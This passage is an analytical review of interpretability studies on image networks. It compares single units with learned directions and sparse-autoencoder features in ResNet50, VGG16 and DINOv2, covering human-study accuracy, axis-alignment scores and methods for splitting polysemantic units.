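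To make the comparison fair, Colin and colleagues matched each unit to a direction. They selected 80 units from each network, spread over many layers. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten directions in the same layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those images. A random choice might have picked noise. Choosing the direction with the most influence on the output would have given directions an unfair advantage, because they hadn't chosen the units that way.

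In the first experiment, participants could sometimes pick the right image without knowing what the unit responded to. If the weakly activating images showed monkeys, and so did one of the two new images, they could simply pick the other one. For the second and third experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones. Where there weren't enough such images, they used broader categories from WordNet. They excluded one unit for which this didn't work.

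| Experiment | Control for category | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The margins of error are about 1.5 percentage points, and all three differences are statistically significant. The advantage of directions in ResNet50 rose from 4.7 points to 8.9 with the control, which suggests that the shortcut had hidden some of that advantage.

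Participants still chose correctly in 76.2% of trials with units, far above the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they did not recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 52% of trials with units, compared with 70% with directions.

But the true baseline may be higher than 50%. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the older version of the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. With a baseline of 60%, the recognition rates would be about 41% for units and 63% for directions. The control for category should have lowered the baseline, but the researchers' own inspection of the trials suggested that it only partly worked.

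### Importance and depth

A direction could be easy to understand but irrelevant to the network. To check this, Colin and colleagues multiplied each unit's or direction's activation by the gradient to estimate its effect on the output, using the 300 images that activated it most. They found no significant difference between units and directions in ResNet50, but the directions mattered slightly more in VGG16. So the directions weren't easier to understand merely because they were less important.

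They also conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth. Accuracy for directions rose with layer depth in both networks, with significant correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But this doesn't establish that the correlations for directions and units differ. With about 80 units per network, the difference in VGG16 could easily be due to chance, and the difference in ResNet50 is borderline. A better test would correlate depth with the gap in accuracy between each unit and its matched direction.

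### A typical unit is not the best unit

The way the researchers chose the directions limits what the study can show about single-unit codes. They picked units without considering how clear the units' patterns were, but they used CRAFT to fit each direction to a set of images and then selected the most prominent of ten. They also didn't search the layer for the unit that best matched each direction's pattern.

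Suppose a unit responds mainly to fences and weakly to spider webs, and its matched direction represents fences alone. Participants will find the direction clearer. But another unit in the layer might respond only to fences, and that unit would be enough to represent the concept. The study is therefore good evidence that a typical direction is easier to understand than a typical unit, but it doesn't show that representing each direction's pattern takes several units.

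Colin and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They built each dictionary around one unit's images, not from a full layer's activations, and they tested only two networks.

### How close are the directions to the axes?

Colin and colleagues also measured how evenly each direction spreads its weight over the units. For a direction **d** in a layer of p units, the axis-alignment score is

(√p − ‖**d**‖₁ / ‖**d**‖₂) / (√p − 1)

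where ‖**d**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖**d**‖₂ is the vector's length. A direction along one axis scores 1, and one with equal weights on all units scores 0.

The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. For example, suppose a direction in a layer of 256 units has a weight of 1 on 100 units and 0 on the rest. The weights sum to 100 and the length is √100 = 10, so their ratio is 10 and the score is (16 − 10) / (16 − 1) = 0.40. A direction spread evenly over about 86 units in the same layer would score 0.45.

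By this measure, the directions seem far from single units, but the same score can describe very different vectors:

| Weights in a layer of 256 units | Score | Cosine with the closest axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on each of 100 units, 0 on the rest | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 on one unit, 0.044 on each of the other 255 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

In the second case, one unit's axis points in nearly the same direction as the dictionary's vector, and the low score comes from many tiny weights. An average of 0.40 therefore doesn't show how well the best single unit could replace a direction. The largest cosine between the direction and any unit's axis would be more informative.

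Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. It may be, but rotating a code that has no superposition would also lower the score.

Participants understood ResNet50 better than VGG16 with directions (85.1% against 81.5%), but the difference with units was not significant (76.2% against 77.1%). Rankings of networks by how many understandable units they have, as in Network Dissection, may therefore partly reflect how well each network's features line up with its units.

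### Splitting a unit

One can also split a polysemantic unit into several, instead of replacing the units with directions. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) do this in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. They look for units that contribute substantially to two classes, then check which units in the previous layer caused the activation in each class. For two breeds of dog, these earlier units should be largely the same. If they differ enough between the classes (a cosine below 0.5), the researchers call the later unit polysemantic.

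Unit 1660 contributed to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a cosine of 0.47. Its incoming weights can be divided into those that mainly serve clocks, **c**₁, those that mainly serve cauliflowers, **c**₂, and the rest, **s**. One new unit receives **s** + **c**₁ and another receives **s** + **c**₂. Because this counts **s** twice, a third unit with the weights **s** enters with a minus sign:

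(**s** + **c**₁) + (**s** + **c**₂) − **s** = **s** + **c**₁ + **c**₂

The original activation therefore stays the same, and so does the network's output.

The method worked well on held-out images. Across all units that met the definition, the new unit for the class in the image had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class, while the new unit for the other class had −9% or −21%. The third unit's activation was close to zero.

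This confirms that some units combine unrelated concepts that are largely separate in the previous layer. Unit 1660 supports both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", so the final layer needs other units to tell them apart.

However, the method needs class labels, handles only two classes at a time and relies on thresholds that Hesse and colleagues chose by hand. They also don't report what share of the layer's units met their definition, so the experiment doesn't show how common such units are.

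### Vision transformers

Many layers in a vision transformer don't apply a ReLU or similar function to each unit, so concepts are less likely to line up with single units, and units should describe the network less well than they do in convolutional networks. In *DUNE* (2026), Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues compared units with ten kinds of learned description, mostly sparse autoencoders, in the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They also tested their own method, DUNE, which splits units without class labels.

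Their coherence score measures how similar the network's own activations are for the 100 images that most activate a unit or direction. They also measured how well each description reproduces the layer's activations, and how similar the directions were when they repeated the training on the same data:

| Description of the layer | Coherence | Variance reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
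| Original units | 36.2 | 100% | (fixed) |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 13.3% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 13.4% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 78.1% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100% | 91.7% |

Even in a transformer, the original units were more coherent than the directions from two kinds of autoencoder. One of these, JumpReLU, reproduced the activations almost perfectly, so accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily make directions easier to understand. Most of the other methods found directions more coherent than the units, but replacing the activations with reconstructions from the TopK, archetypal or matching pursuit autoencoder lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to between 81.3% and 82.9%.

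The ranking also varied between networks. Three AI models judged which of two sets of strongly activating images had the clearer common theme. In DINOv2, units won 43% of their comparisons and the basic autoencoder 35%, but in a transformer trained with labels, units won 40% and the basic autoencoder 49%.

The answer also depends on the measure of quality. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders on vision transformers and compared several common measures. One is how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description, and another is how similar the feature's images are. These two didn't clearly correlate, so an autoencoder's features may beat units on one measure but not on the other.

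How well people understand the directions varies between transformers too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw where a direction was active in some images, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new one. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained with labels and 71 for DINOv2. The study didn't test single units, so it can't show whether people understand the directions better than units.

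DUNE's results give some support to units. Like the method by Hesse and colleagues, DUNE divides a unit's incoming weights so that the parts add up to the original. But it finds the groups by clustering the contributions from the previous layer, and it leaves a unit unchanged if there is only one cluster. In one configuration, Bağcı and colleagues found that it split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units and left the other 95, about one in eight, unchanged. Splitting the units at random gave much worse results, so the improvement didn't come just from having more units.
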